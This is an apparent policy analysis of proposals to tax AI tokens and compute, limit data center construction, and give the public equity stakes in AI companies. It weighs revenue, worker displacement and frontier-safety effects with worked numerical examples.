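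Only the AI company sees everything its model does to produce an answer, so it could misreport the number of tokens it uses. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company hosting the model should check the count and report the tax due. The cloud company would first try to verify the count without looking inside the model. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average token use, and as a last resort it would inspect the model itself. Cloud companies already record how much compute their customers use and whether it is for training or inference.

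Safety regulators could also use those records, for instance to detect large training runs that developers had not reported. But a tax on inference alone gives companies a reason to pass off inference as training. Some AI companies also own the data centers they use, so they would be auditing themselves. Irwin and colleagues would put the same duties on these companies, and list models that people run on their own equipment as a problem for further research.

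One proposal would tax only final consumers, because taxing businesses' purchases can distort what they invest in and produce. But this would exempt an insurer that buys AI to replace its claims handlers, and so could leave untaxed much of the AI use that displaces workers. Tom Steyer, a 2026 candidate for governor of California, proposed the reverse, a token tax on large-scale corporate use, with consumers exempt.

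Irwin and colleagues also compare the token tax with a tax on floating-point operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. They judge both taxes easy to audit, but think the tax on calculations poses a high risk to innovation and the token tax a low one. Someone who wants to slow frontier development could see this as a reason to tax calculations, since that tax would apply to training.

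### How long does a price rise last?

AI is getting cheaper so quickly that a modest tax may make little difference to customers. The research group Epoch AI (September 2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If costs fall at a steady rate, the time it takes to offset a tax is:

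years = ln(1 + tax rate) / ln 13

For illustration, falling costs would offset a tax that raises costs by 10% in ln 1.1 / ln 13 = 0.037 years, or about two weeks. They would offset a tax that doubles costs in about 100 days, and a 3% tax in about four. Even after that, customers under the 10% tax would keep paying 10% more than they otherwise would, but they would reach each price only two weeks later. If an insurer were waiting for AI to become cheap enough to replace its claims handlers, a 10% tax would delay the replacement by about two weeks.

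This calculation applies to a fixed capability, such as handling claims to a certain standard. A frontier developer is trying to build something more capable than any existing model, so that capability has no earlier price to fall from. If a compute tax raises the developer's costs by 10% and its budget stays the same, it can buy 9% less compute for every run, however efficient its methods become. The delay depends on how fast training methods improve and budgets grow, which Epoch AI's figure does not measure. A developer that raised more money from investors to cover the tax might not be delayed at all.

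A token tax would not have even this effect. If the same developer paid a 10% tax on every token it sold but nothing on training, training on a chip would cost it as much as before. The tax could slow its next model only by reducing its sales or profit, and that reduction would be small if customers paid the tax and kept buying.

The fixed-capability calculation does apply to some misuse. Once a model can guide a novice through making a virus, a 10% tax makes a given criminal wait about two weeks longer before he can afford to use it.

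### Raising money from an activity while shrinking it

Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, argue that a tax cannot do well at both slowing AI and raising revenue. A tax that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI, because sharply reducing AI use would leave less to tax. They add that a compute tax would bring in less as training became more efficient.

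How serious this conflict is depends on how strongly companies respond to the tax. The following illustration assumes that companies would buy $500 billion of compute without a tax. A 1% rise in price reduces the amount they buy by about 1% if their response is mild and about 3% if it is strong.

| Compute tax | Mild response: cut in compute | Mild response: revenue | Strong response: cut in compute | Strong response: revenue |
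|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | $45 billion | 25% | $38 billion |
| 50% | 33% | $167 billion | 70% | $74 billion |
| 100% | 50% | $250 billion | 88% | $63 billion |

Raising the tax from 10% to 50% increases revenue and reduces compute, whether companies respond mildly or strongly. The two goals conflict only if companies respond strongly and the tax is above 50%, when further increases reduce both compute and revenue. Gordon and Patel are therefore too pessimistic about high taxes if companies respond mildly. They are right about the rates that Casar and Wyden have in mind, because with a mild response a 3% tax would cut compute by only about 3%.

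Political dependence on the revenue could be a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The Work Protection Administration would give priority to permanent, full-time jobs. If it received $6 billion from $200 billion of AI sales and each job cost $100,000, it would support 60,000 people. A safety order that cut those sales by 20% would remove the money for 12,000 of them. Casar's rate would rise with unemployment, but that would help only after people had lost their jobs. Kelly's fund would start owing the Treasury $30 billion, so a slowdown in AI would also delay repayment. Wyden's minimum would lose less revenue if a regulator delayed a model's release, because data centers would still have costs during the delay.

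Irwin and colleagues worry that a state that taxes AI instead of workers would, like one that relies on oil revenue, have little reason to look after its people. They want token taxes adopted before governments reach that point. But the more a government relied on a token tax, the more it would resemble the oil state, and the harder it would be for it to order a pause. Virginia's yearly cap and two-year limit make such dependence less likely, though they also weaken any effect on electricity use.

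### Who pays, and who leaves?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, objects that AI taxes would slow productivity growth. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* notes that the Congressional Budget Office projects productivity growth of 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035, whereas growth often exceeded 3% in the 1960s. ITIF also argues that higher costs would discourage small firms in particular and slow work such as drug development and weather forecasting.

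A 3% tax would probably do little such harm, since falling costs would offset it in about four days. The objection is much stronger against a tax high enough to slow frontier development, because a general compute tax that high would also slow useful work. A government could reduce that loss by taxing only very large training runs, but it would then raise much less money for displaced workers.

Michel, at Cato, argues that workers would end up paying. A tax on chips or data centers would raise costs for every business that uses AI, and those businesses would pass the costs on. Companies would also invest less, so workers would have fewer good tools and earn lower wages. Michel cites a review of research suggesting that 1% more capital per worker raises wages by about 3%. That evidence comes from technologies that mostly made workers more productive, while supporters of AI taxes fear that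 AI will replace workers. Even if Michel is right about average wages, a jobs program could still leave laid-off workers better off, at the expense of other workers.

A tax on receipts can also take a much larger share of profit than its rate. Lautz and colleagues calculate that a 4% gross receipts tax could take 40%, or even 200%, of a company's net income. It would take 40% if the company keeps 10 cents of each dollar as profit, and 200% if it keeps 2 cents. A data center operator with such thin margins would have to raise its prices or close.

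Michel and Lautz and colleagues prefer to rely on existing taxes on profits and investment income, which they expect to capture any unusually large gains from AI. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A worker who loses a job this year cannot wait for those companies to become profitable, which is an argument for taxing sales even though it hurts firms with thin margins.

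All three groups of critics warn that companies would move abroad, and ITIF notes that AI firms are already looking at Brazil and Mexico for data centers. A token tax is a good answer to this if the government collects it where the customer is, as Irwin and colleagues propose. A developer that moved its chips to Brazil would still owe tax on its American sales. But training has no customers, so a tax on it can't be collected this way. If a data center tax drove training abroad, the United States would lose the revenue, and its inspectors would lose access to the data centers. Virginia's tax is too small to justify moving a training run, but a 50% compute tax might be large enough.

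Wyden's staff have not decided how to treat foreign data centers that serve Americans. They suggest that non-tax barriers and the US lead in infrastructure might keep companies from leaving. They have been firmer about data centers in space, which would owe the tax on services to US customers.

ITIF doubts that the problem these taxes are meant to solve will arise. It estimates that at most 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation. It also calculates that labor's share of income would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year to reduce tax revenue, compared with a historical decline of about 0.1% a year. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, defends the Casar bill as a precaution that would raise little money if the predicted job losses never came. She is only partly right. The highest rates would apply only if ITIF turned out to be wrong about job losses, but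 a 3% tax on a fast-growing industry could raise a lot even with full employment.

Michel adds that AI is too small a tax base, since even a 100% tax on an optimistic $1.4 trillion of AI spending would not cover the federal deficit. But Casar's program has a much smaller aim. If all that spending were taxable, a 3% tax would raise $42 billion, three times the cost of the 142,393 jobs in the earlier illustration. The actual revenue would be lower because much of the $1.4 trillion pays for construction and equipment.

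### Paying for oversight

A tax too low to slow frontier development could still fund government oversight of it. Faivre and Cen say that governments struggle to compete with private companies for AI experts and that much government oversight work is short of money. One percent of the $1.76 billion that Salinas expects from an electricity tax is $17.6 million, well above what Congress set aside for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in fiscal year 2026.

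The main federal proposals don't reserve any money for this. Casar's bill would put all the tax revenue into the jobs trust fund. It would also authorize $20 million a year for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study AI's effects on work, at least twice what the center received for evaluating frontier models. The stated aims of Kelly's fund include "mitigating harms associated with increased adoption of artificial intelligence", but the bill's programs are for workers and small businesses. Wyden's staff asked for comments on how to use the money and gave priority to people harmed economically by AI. New York lawmaker Alex Bores has proposed spending some AI tax revenue on safety oversight, as well as on retraining and direct payments to citizens, according to Blockchain News' *NY Lawmaker Proposes AI Dividend*.

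Earmarking a share of the revenue would help reduce catastrophic risk if the main obstacle were a lack of staff. The money could pay for specialists who test whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, or who check how well a company protects its weights. But a developer could cooperate with every test and release the model anyway, unless another law allowed the agency to stop it. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass a tax by simple majority, but the power to block a release would probably need a separate bill.

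If the agency received a percentage of AI sales, it would cut its own budget whenever it delayed a popular model. Funding it through a fixed yearly fee on frontier developers would leave inspectors with no financial reason to let a model through. An agency with a budget of $100 million, for example, could charge five companies $20 million each, whether or not they released anything that year. All the revenue from the tax on sales could then go to displaced workers.

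## Do limits on data centers restrain frontier AI?

A tax on AI lets companies keep building as long as they pay, but many people who live near a planned data center want something more direct. Governments have mainly responded by either making data centers pay for the grid equipment they need or pausing construction. Charging for grid equipment can protect households from higher bills, but it may also help companies build. A pause might slow frontier training, though developers have several ways around it.

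### Making data centers pay for the grid

A utility has to build lines and substations before a data center opens, based on how much power the operator expects to use. If the operator uses less, the utility may recover the cost from other customers, as Faivre and Cen explain, so household bills can rise to pay for unneeded equipment. A large-user tariff, which sets prices and contract terms for the biggest customers, is meant to prevent this.

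Ohio adopted such a tariff in July 2025 for customers of the utility AEP Ohio. New data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less, according to Power Magazine. The law firm Vorys notes that the old minimum was 65%, that 85% is the maximum on the new sliding scale, and that existing data centers must follow the new terms if they expand by more than 25 megawatts. Operators must also post more collateral.

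Suppose a data center reserves 100 megawatts at $10,000 per megawatt per month, then uses only 40. The utility expected $1 million a month. It collects $400,000 if the data center pays only for the capacity it uses, and $850,000 if the data center must pay for at least 85% of the capacity it reserved. Over 12 years, that minimum cuts the shortfall that other customers might have to cover from $86.4 million to $21.6 million.

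Some in Ohio doubt that the tariff protects them. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) cites its own expert's testimony that the tariff could "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers", and points out that AEP told investors the minimums were raising its revenue. The manufacturers are not neutral, since their energy group had signed a rival settlement with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The state's consumer advocate backed the version that passed. But the tariff covers only the cost of delivering electricity, not the price of the electricity itself, which rises across the region when demand exceeds supply.

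The tariff applies regardless of what the chips compute. If anything, an operator that must pay for 85 megawatts saves less by leaving chips idle, so it has a reason to fill quiet hours with training. The tariff also allowed construction to resume. AEP Ohio had stopped connecting new data centers, and the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio ordered it to lift that moratorium "as soon as possible" (PUCO, 2025).

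The House tried to spread the idea nationally by passing the Ratepayer Protection Act 417 to 3 on September 16, 2026. Under its standard, data centers with a peak demand of 100 megawatts or more would pay the full extra cost of the grid upgrades they require. They would provide financial guarantees before work started and would still owe the money if they canceled their power contracts, according to PRIA. States would have to consider the standard within two years, but they could reject it.

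Senate Democrats objected to that choice. Minority leader Chuck Schumer called the bill "toothless", and it failed on September 30 with 57 of the 60 votes it needed (Roll Call, *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again*, 2026). Google and Microsoft had supported it (Davidson and Portuondo, *House Panel Narrows Bill To Protect Ratepayers From Data Center Hikes*, 2026). In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce*, one supporter said the bill would help the United States "win the race for AI dominance". Few people who fear that race would expect such a bill to slow it.

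A mandatory version soon became law as part of the much larger Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on December 3 (The White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). The act directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and grid upgrades. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports an estimate from the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a sponsor of the act, that data centers could contribute $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, about $35 billion more than under the previous policy. If households would otherwise have paid all of that $35 billion, the act would save each of roughly 130 million US households around $27 a year. That is about a month's worth of the increase Tran estimated for the Mid-Atlantic region.

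The same law speeds up permits for power plants, transmission lines and pipelines, narrows environmental reviews and limits lawsuits. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy*, calls it "very much a data center bill" because power is the biggest obstacle to bringing AI infrastructure online. Senator Jeff Merkley agreed that data centers should pay their share but voted against advancing the bill, partly because it could make gas-powered data centers easier to build. Greenwood (2026), in *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*, reports that Sanders also voted no.

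This is an example of dilution. Congress offered a remedy for complaints about electricity bills and, in the same law, removed one of the few physical constraints on frontier training without requiring any safety measure in return. Some opponents of data centers may now lose interest, but others object to noise, water use or AI itself, and the law does much less to address those objections.

### Stopping construction

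Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, 2026. It would halt the "construction or upgrading" of AI data centers until Congress passes a law that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people", according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The halt would end only when a later law expressly terminates it.

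The bill covers data centers that draw more than 20 megawatts and use either high-performance server racks or liquid cooling, along with any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. Its sponsors want the later law to include the safety, electricity and labor rules described earlier. They also want it to give local communities a veto, end data center subsidies and include measures to prevent job displacement. The bill would also stop exports of computing equipment to countries without comparable AI rules, according to Asterisk.

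These conditions can't bind a later Congress, which could end the moratorium with a one-sentence law and pass none of the safety rules, so they are best understood as the sponsors' opening demands.

The House version, introduced in June, had nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Representative Frank Pallone also called for a national moratorium that month. E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump* reports that he would chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee if Democrats won the House in November, and Blum refers to Democratic control next year. As chair, he could hold hearings and a committee vote. But the president has just signed a law to speed up construction, so he is very unlikely to sign a moratorium.

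Moratoriums have done better in states and towns. The Cato Institute counted 116 municipal moratoriums at the end of June 2026. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) reports that at least 15 states had considered one by late July. Maine's legislature passed LD 307, which would have barred permits until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt one project with strong local support. New York became the first state with a moratorium when its governor issued an executive order that pauses, for up to a year, state environmental permits for data centers using at least 50 megawatts. State officials must use the time to identify possible new rules.

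Many local moratoriums are short and cover small buildings. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, a policy guide that favors them, cites a 180-day moratorium in Coweta County, Georgia, and a one-year moratorium in Groton, Connecticut, on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet. Groton later banned those larger than 12,500 square feet. The largest data centers can span several football fields, so a company planning one would look elsewhere.

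A data center project blocked in one place may not have to move far. The institute describes one that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line into Mississippi, close enough for the same people to breathe its exhaust. Utilities also spread electricity costs across their whole service area, so a town that refuses a data center can still help pay for one in a neighboring town. For both reasons, the institute wants state and federal moratoriums as well as local ones.

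### From a building site to a frontier model

Even a national halt would leave every existing data center running. If it spared buildings already under construction, computing capacity would keep growing for a while, and a short halt might end before developers noticed a shortage. The words "or upgrading" matter because a company that could replace old chips with new ones in the same building could add a lot of compute without new construction.

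Developers could also shift compute from customers to training and research. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, split equally between the two uses, and would have doubled the total every year. Under a complete freeze, it moves 30 units from customers, bringing training and research to 80 units. Suppose also that better methods triple each unit's productivity every year, with or without the freeze. The table compares the company's productive training power, with its starting level set to 1.

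| Length of freeze | Training power without a freeze | Training power with a freeze | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 | 4.8 | 1.5 months |
| 2 years | 36 | 14.4 | 6 months |
| 3 years | 216 | 43.2 | 11 months |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern probably holds. A one-year freeze sets the company back very little because it can shift compute once and keep improving its methods. It can't shift the same 30 units twice, so longer freezes set it back more. The result also depends heavily on how much a freeze slows the improvement of methods, since researchers need compute to test new ideas. If the freeze cut their progress from threefold to twofold a year, then after two years the company would be almost a year behind instead of six months.

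The customers would lose 60% of their compute immediately. Prices would probably rise, and an insurer that had planned to replace its claims handlers might wait. That would please people who worry about jobs. But in this case the freeze would slow ordinary business use well before frontier research, which is the wrong order for preventing catastrophe. Investors limit how far a company can cut customers' compute, because serving fewer customers brings in less money for the next training run.

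Companies could build abroad instead. In Asterisk, Purser points to Singapore, which stopped new data centers from 2019 to 2022 while construction continued elsewhere in the region. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to data centers in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Analysts expect data center capacity in the Middle East to grow from 1 to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. If 100,000 chips draw 150 megawatts, as in the earlier tax example, the additional 2.3 gigawatts could power fifteen clusters of that size.

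The export clause in the Sanders bill addresses this problem, and it could be effective in the short run because the United States has a lot of influence over the supply of advanced chips. Purser objects that the clause would use that influence to promote American labor and environmental priorities that other countries have no reason to adopt. Purser also warns that long-lasting export controls encourage countries such as China to develop their own chips. A clause that required only comparable rules on frontier safety would be easier for an ally to accept.

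Members of both parties often reject a moratorium because foreign rivals would not have to stop. In the example, a competitor that began six months behind and kept growing at the old pace would catch up by the end of a two-year freeze. Whether the world would then be in more danger depends on the competitor. If it was as careful as the American company, the main loss would be commercial, but if it released its model weights publicly, criminals could get them despite the American moratorium.

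Another danger is that training compute could rise unusually fast when a freeze ends. Companies could spend the two years buying chips, reserving land and arranging electricity, with help from the new permitting law. If the company in the example then caught up to the 400 units it would otherwise have had, and again gave half to training, its training compute would rise from 80 units to 200, an increase that would normally take sixteen months. The rise would not be immediate, because buildings take time to finish, but safety teams could still have less time than usual to study each model before the next one arrived. The pause would have been useful only if researchers and legislators had made progress during it.

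### What a halt could buy

The best argument for a moratorium is that power and buildings are a bottleneck that officials can see. A 500-megawatt data center is hard to hide, while an inspector can't tell from outside whether a company has found a better training method. If Blum is right that power is the constraint on AI infrastructure, restrictions on where companies can use power should eventually limit frontier training, at least if they last for years and companies can't build elsewhere.

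Supporters also want time to write new rules. Sanders said when announcing the bill that "Congress is way behind", and the AI Now Institute recommends that even a local moratorium last at least 180 days so that residents can help write the rules. Brookings is skeptical of moratoriums and doubts that they will slow the national expansion, but it accepts that they can provide this time. It wants governments to use the time to collect data and negotiate agreements between companies and communities. New York's order comes close to this, because it assigns a specific job to one agency.

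Parts of the left see a moratorium mostly as a way to bargain. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* calls it "the only leverage we have" to win democratic control over AI, and describes farmers, suburban homeowners and teenagers opposing data centers together. The leverage could be real, because a company that expects to earn billions from a new data center loses money every month it waits, and might accept safety tests it would otherwise fight. But the company would offer the cheapest concession first, and the new federal law shows what that is likely to be.

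Opposition to data centers crosses party lines. Cato names Sanders, Pallone, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Republican representative Nancy Mace as supporters of some kind of federal limit, but they want different things. PYMNTS reports that Hawley wanted Congress to pass the Ratepayer Protection Act before allowing more construction, so his condition was about grid costs. Denver's moratorium, which Sanders has cited in support of the national bill, came from concerns about land use and electricity, according to Purser. If data center limits became closely tied to partisan fights over energy, later safety rules could be harder to pass.

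Cato objects to the whole approach, arguing that several studies leave doubt about whether data centers are to blame for higher electricity rates, that golf courses use far more water, and that a national ban would interfere in decisions about individual plots of land. Cato is right about water nationally, but the national comparison doesn't help someone whose well has run dry. On electricity rates, the PJM monitor's findings are evidence against Cato's argument for one large region. Decisions about individual plots also affect more people than the neighbors, because utilities spread the costs of data centers across their customers. Cato's alternative, energy reform that increases supply, might well reduce bills, but it would also give frontier developers more electricity for training.

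Purser's narrower objection is that the limits could also cover data centers that aren't used for AI. AI accounted for only about a quarter of data center work in 2025, and online banking and video streaming companies may also need more than 20 megawatts and densely packed racks.

### Aiming a halt at the frontier

Raising the size threshold would probably help, but only to a point. At the power use and chip speed assumed earlier, 20 megawatts supports about 13,000 chips, enough to reach the state frontier laws' threshold of 10^26 operations in about 87 days. So the Sanders threshold is not absurdly low if the aim is to catch every model those laws cover. A threshold of 500 megawatts would spare nearly all banks and hospitals and still catch the biggest clusters, but a developer could stay under it by linking several smaller sites for one training run.

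A high threshold also does less for household bills. Ten 50-megawatt data centers put as much demand on the grid as one 500-megawatt data center, but they would fall below the threshold, and their neighbors would get no relief. The two goals call for different thresholds, as Tinbergen's rule would predict.

Legislators could avoid this by setting conditions based on what a data center does as well as its size. Every operator would have to pay for its grid connection and bring enough new power before building. Operators that host large training runs would also have to report those runs, show that the model weights would be hard to steal, and refuse customers who had not completed the required safety tests. A data center that served only a bank would therefore face only the grid conditions, and a developer could not avoid the additional ones by paying its neighbors' electricity bills.

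Such a rule would also have to cover new chips in old buildings, or developers would train their models there. It would work better if the halt ended in stages. For example, if an operator could add 20% to its computing capacity each quarter, its capacity would roughly double in a year, and inspectors could stop the next increase if a model failed its tests. With these changes, the rule would be close to a license for frontier training, enforced through building permits.

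## Would public ownership of AI companies share the gains and restrain them?

Taxes and building permits put pressure on an AI company from outside. If the public owned part of the company, it would share in the profits and could vote on how the company behaves. The profits could help people who lose work to AI, and the votes might restrain a developer that was taking dangerous risks. In June 2026, Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies.

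### Paying a tax in shares

A share usually gives its owner a right to income, from dividends or from selling the share. It also usually gives its owner a right to vote, mainly for the board of directors, which hires and oversees the chief executive.

When a company pays a tax in shares, it creates new ones and gives them to the government. Under the Sanders bill, according to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a company with 100 shares would issue 100 more to the Treasury, and its existing investors would then own half of the company instead of all of it.

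A cash tax takes money that a developer could have spent on chips. A tax in shares takes value from the developer's shareholders but leaves its cash untouched, so it can train as much as before. The tax also works on companies that have no profits yet. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, the law article that inspired the bill, Bearer-Friend and Polcz point out that it reaches foreign investors too, because new shares dilute every owner. They expect opponents to argue in court that the tax takes private property without compensation. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they note that the Supreme Court has accepted taxes in forms other than cash. In 1929 it let Maryland collect one in oyster shells.

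### The Sanders bill

Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company would owe the 50% tax if it took in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI chips and computers, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. That compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the state frontier laws. A maker of warehouse robots could owe the tax despite having little to do with catastrophic risk. A new developer funded by investors would not owe it while it had no sales, even if it trained the most dangerous model in the country. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business.

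Sanders calls it a one-time tax, but a company would owe more shares whenever it issued new ones. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and the public owns half. It sells $10 billion of new shares to pay for training and gives the public fund an equal number for free. If the company is then worth $110 billion, the fund has $55 billion, the new investors have $10 billion and the earlier private owners have $45 billion, which is $5 billion less than before. The earlier owners gain only if each dollar raised adds more than two dollars to the company's value. The requirement could slow frontier training by making it harder to finance, although a developer could borrow instead.

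A new seven-member body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would manage the fund and cast all its votes. The president would choose the members from lists written by the Senate majority leader and the House speaker, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four members could belong to one party, and one would represent public safety or national security. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would also have to publish its votes at least every three months.

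The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The bill authorizes Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, on direct payments or on things such as health care, education and housing, so it doesn't guarantee anyone a check.

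The source of the cash is also unclear. Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor, points out that AI companies rarely pay dividends. If dividends had to cover the full 5%, or $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders would receive as much as the public. The fund could sell shares instead, as Avi-Yonah (2026) notes in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, but its ownership would then shrink. If it sold 5% of its shares every year and the companies issued no new ones, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that a fund this large could sell shares regularly without losing influence, which is hard to reconcile with a decline of that size. They also suggest borrowing against the shares, which would preserve the fund's votes, but it would eventually have to repay the loans.

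### Smaller stakes

Bearer-Friend and Polcz did not originally want the public to own a controlling stake. They left the tax rate to politicians and described several kinds of shares a company could hand over. It could issue more of its existing kinds of shares, as in the Sanders bill. It could move its AI business into a separate company and give the public shares in it. Or it could create a new kind of share with the board seats, votes and profit rights that Congress wanted. If the government gave the shares directly to individuals, they would get the money but little influence, since most small shareholders are passive.

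OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier proposed an American Equity Fund. According to minami's *Summary* of his essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, companies would pay the fund 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, landowners would pay it 2.5% of their land's value in dollars, and the proceeds would go to all adult citizens. If the fund kept the shares, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 27 years. But Altman meant the fund to share wealth, not to give the government control.

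Faivre and Cen describe a 2026 OpenAI policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, as a revival of this idea. OpenAI's version, the Public Wealth Fund, would get part of its starting money from AI companies and invest in both AI firms and other businesses, according to *OpenAI proposes robot taxes, wealth fund, four-day work week*. Investing outside AI would make the fund's payments less dependent on AI, but would not by itself give the public any say over a frontier developer.

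By July, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the Trump administration a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times in *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). At a $1 trillion valuation, the stake would be worth $50 billion, and paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $7. Altman also suggested that other leading AI companies give 5% each, according to Moon in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026). Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect a voluntary deal like this to give the government no voting rights, and suspect that companies would want lighter regulation in return.

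### Votes and vetoes

A fund that received only income from AI companies would give the public no power to stop a dangerous model. To affect catastrophic risk, the public would need votes or a veto over company decisions.

Owning half of a company does not always bring half the votes. Suppose a company has 100 ordinary shares with one vote each and 10 founders' shares with ten votes each. If it gave the public 110 new ordinary shares, the public would own half the company but have only 35% of the votes. The Sanders bill avoids this by requiring companies to issue new shares of every class, including founders' shares.

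In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the public equal representation on each board. The bill would require the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow, which could be more than half if many private shareholders didn't vote. Directors normally have to look after the company's interests, but these directors could put public safety ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

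Suppose five of a developer's ten directors represent the public, and the company needs board approval to spend $5 billion on a training run. If all five vote no, the vote is tied and the run doesn't go ahead. They could also block a merger with a careless competitor or the appointment of a reckless chief executive. But boards don't normally vote on every model release. If the chief executive already had the authority to release models, five directors could not revoke that authority with a tied vote. They would have to bargain, for example by refusing to approve next year's budget until outside experts had tested the model.

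Directors can also get internal information about the company. Long before the public knew that a new model existed, directors could ask how well the company protects its model weights, or how much of its research its own models now do. To use that access well, they would need technical advisers and time to study the answers.

Avi-Yonah would prefer a "golden share", which lets the government control certain decisions however little of the company it owns. The British government has used such shares in privatized utilities, and the Trump administration obtained one in US Steel as a condition of the company's merger with Nippon Steel. In an AI company, a golden share could let the government veto the release of an untested model or the transfer of weights to a poorly protected data center. It would address catastrophic risk better than ordinary shareholder votes because the company would have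 to bring those decisions to the government. But a golden share with no right to income would not help displaced workers.

Public directors might have the most trouble reducing the danger that comes from competition. If one developer delays a model, its competitors may carry on and take its customers. A commission with votes in all of them could ask them to slow down together, but the Sanders bill forbids it to use its votes in a way that coordinates "the competitive conduct" of competing companies. A court might decide that a joint delay breaks this rule. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the rule when public directors at every company have the same goals, and fears that these directors would reduce competition. Congress could address both concerns by allowing joint safety measures while still banning agreements on prices or customers.

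### Would dividends make people want faster AI?

If millions of people received money from AI companies, they might oppose safety measures that reduced the companies' value. Alaska, whose Permanent Fund invests money from oil and pays residents a yearly dividend, offers some evidence. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. The fund holds over $89 billion, or about $120,000 per resident, according to the sponsors' summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

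Alaskans have strongly defended the dividend. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% rejected using some of the fund's earnings to help balance the state budget. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half during a budget crisis, and in 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore it. Despite this public support, legislators have often paid less than the old formula required.

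This history shows that people will fight for a yearly check, but not that the check makes them want more drilling. Oil also supports many Alaskan jobs and much of the state budget, so it is hard to isolate the dividend's effect on support for drilling. The Permanent Fund invests in many industries around the world, so stopping drilling in one place would have little effect on the next payment.

The Sanders fund would be much more exposed, because it would start with only shares in AI, chip and robotics companies. Suppose a safety order delayed several models and the fund lost 20% of its value for a year. If Congress had been paying out the full 5% in checks, each person's check would fall from about $1,030 to $820, and a family of four would lose more than $800. Politicians would have good reason to fear angering those families.

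Private shareholders, however, already want growth. The commission would replace half of their ownership and cast its votes partly for public safety, so the bill would probably encourage more caution within a company. The greater danger is in Congress, which would decide how to spend up to $350 billion a year from AI companies while writing the laws that restrain them. Its leaders would also draw up the lists of possible commissioners.

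However, Avi-Yonah points out that if AI did serious harm, voters might blame the government for failing to stop a company it partly owned. The prospect of blame could make officials more careful, although Avi-Yonah thinks it could also discourage politicians from taking a stake at all.

A government could reduce the conflict by separating the money from the veto. The fund would gradually sell most of its AI shares and invest the proceeds in other industries, while a safety agency kept a golden share in each frontier developer. If AI made up only 10% of the fund, the same 20% fall would reduce each person's payment by about $20 instead of $206. The agency would have no financial reason to approve a dangerous model, and it would keep its veto no matter how many shares the fund sold.

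### Favoritism or democratic control?

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie think tank, opposes government stakes in AI companies. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that a government whose income depended on OpenAI and Anthropic would want those companies, rather than their customers or competitors, to make the money, and might write rules to protect them. Investing in more companies would solve this, but Leicht thinks the result would be a clumsy copy of the stock market, and that raising the existing corporate income tax would be simpler.

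Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that co-ownership would bring democratic control as well as revenue. Public directors could block harmful decisions. The commission's fixed terms and public voting records would make it harder for a president to make private deals with companies. They compare the commission's independence to the Federal Reserve's.

Leicht has the better argument about income. Corporate income tax already gives the government 21% of taxable profits, and because it applies to every industry, it gives the government less reason to favor a few AI developers. Its main weakness is that it raises nothing from unprofitable developers. It also gives the public no way to stop a training run, so it doesn't replace the votes that Bearer-Friend and Polcz want. A golden share could provide some of that control without tying the budget to OpenAI's share price.

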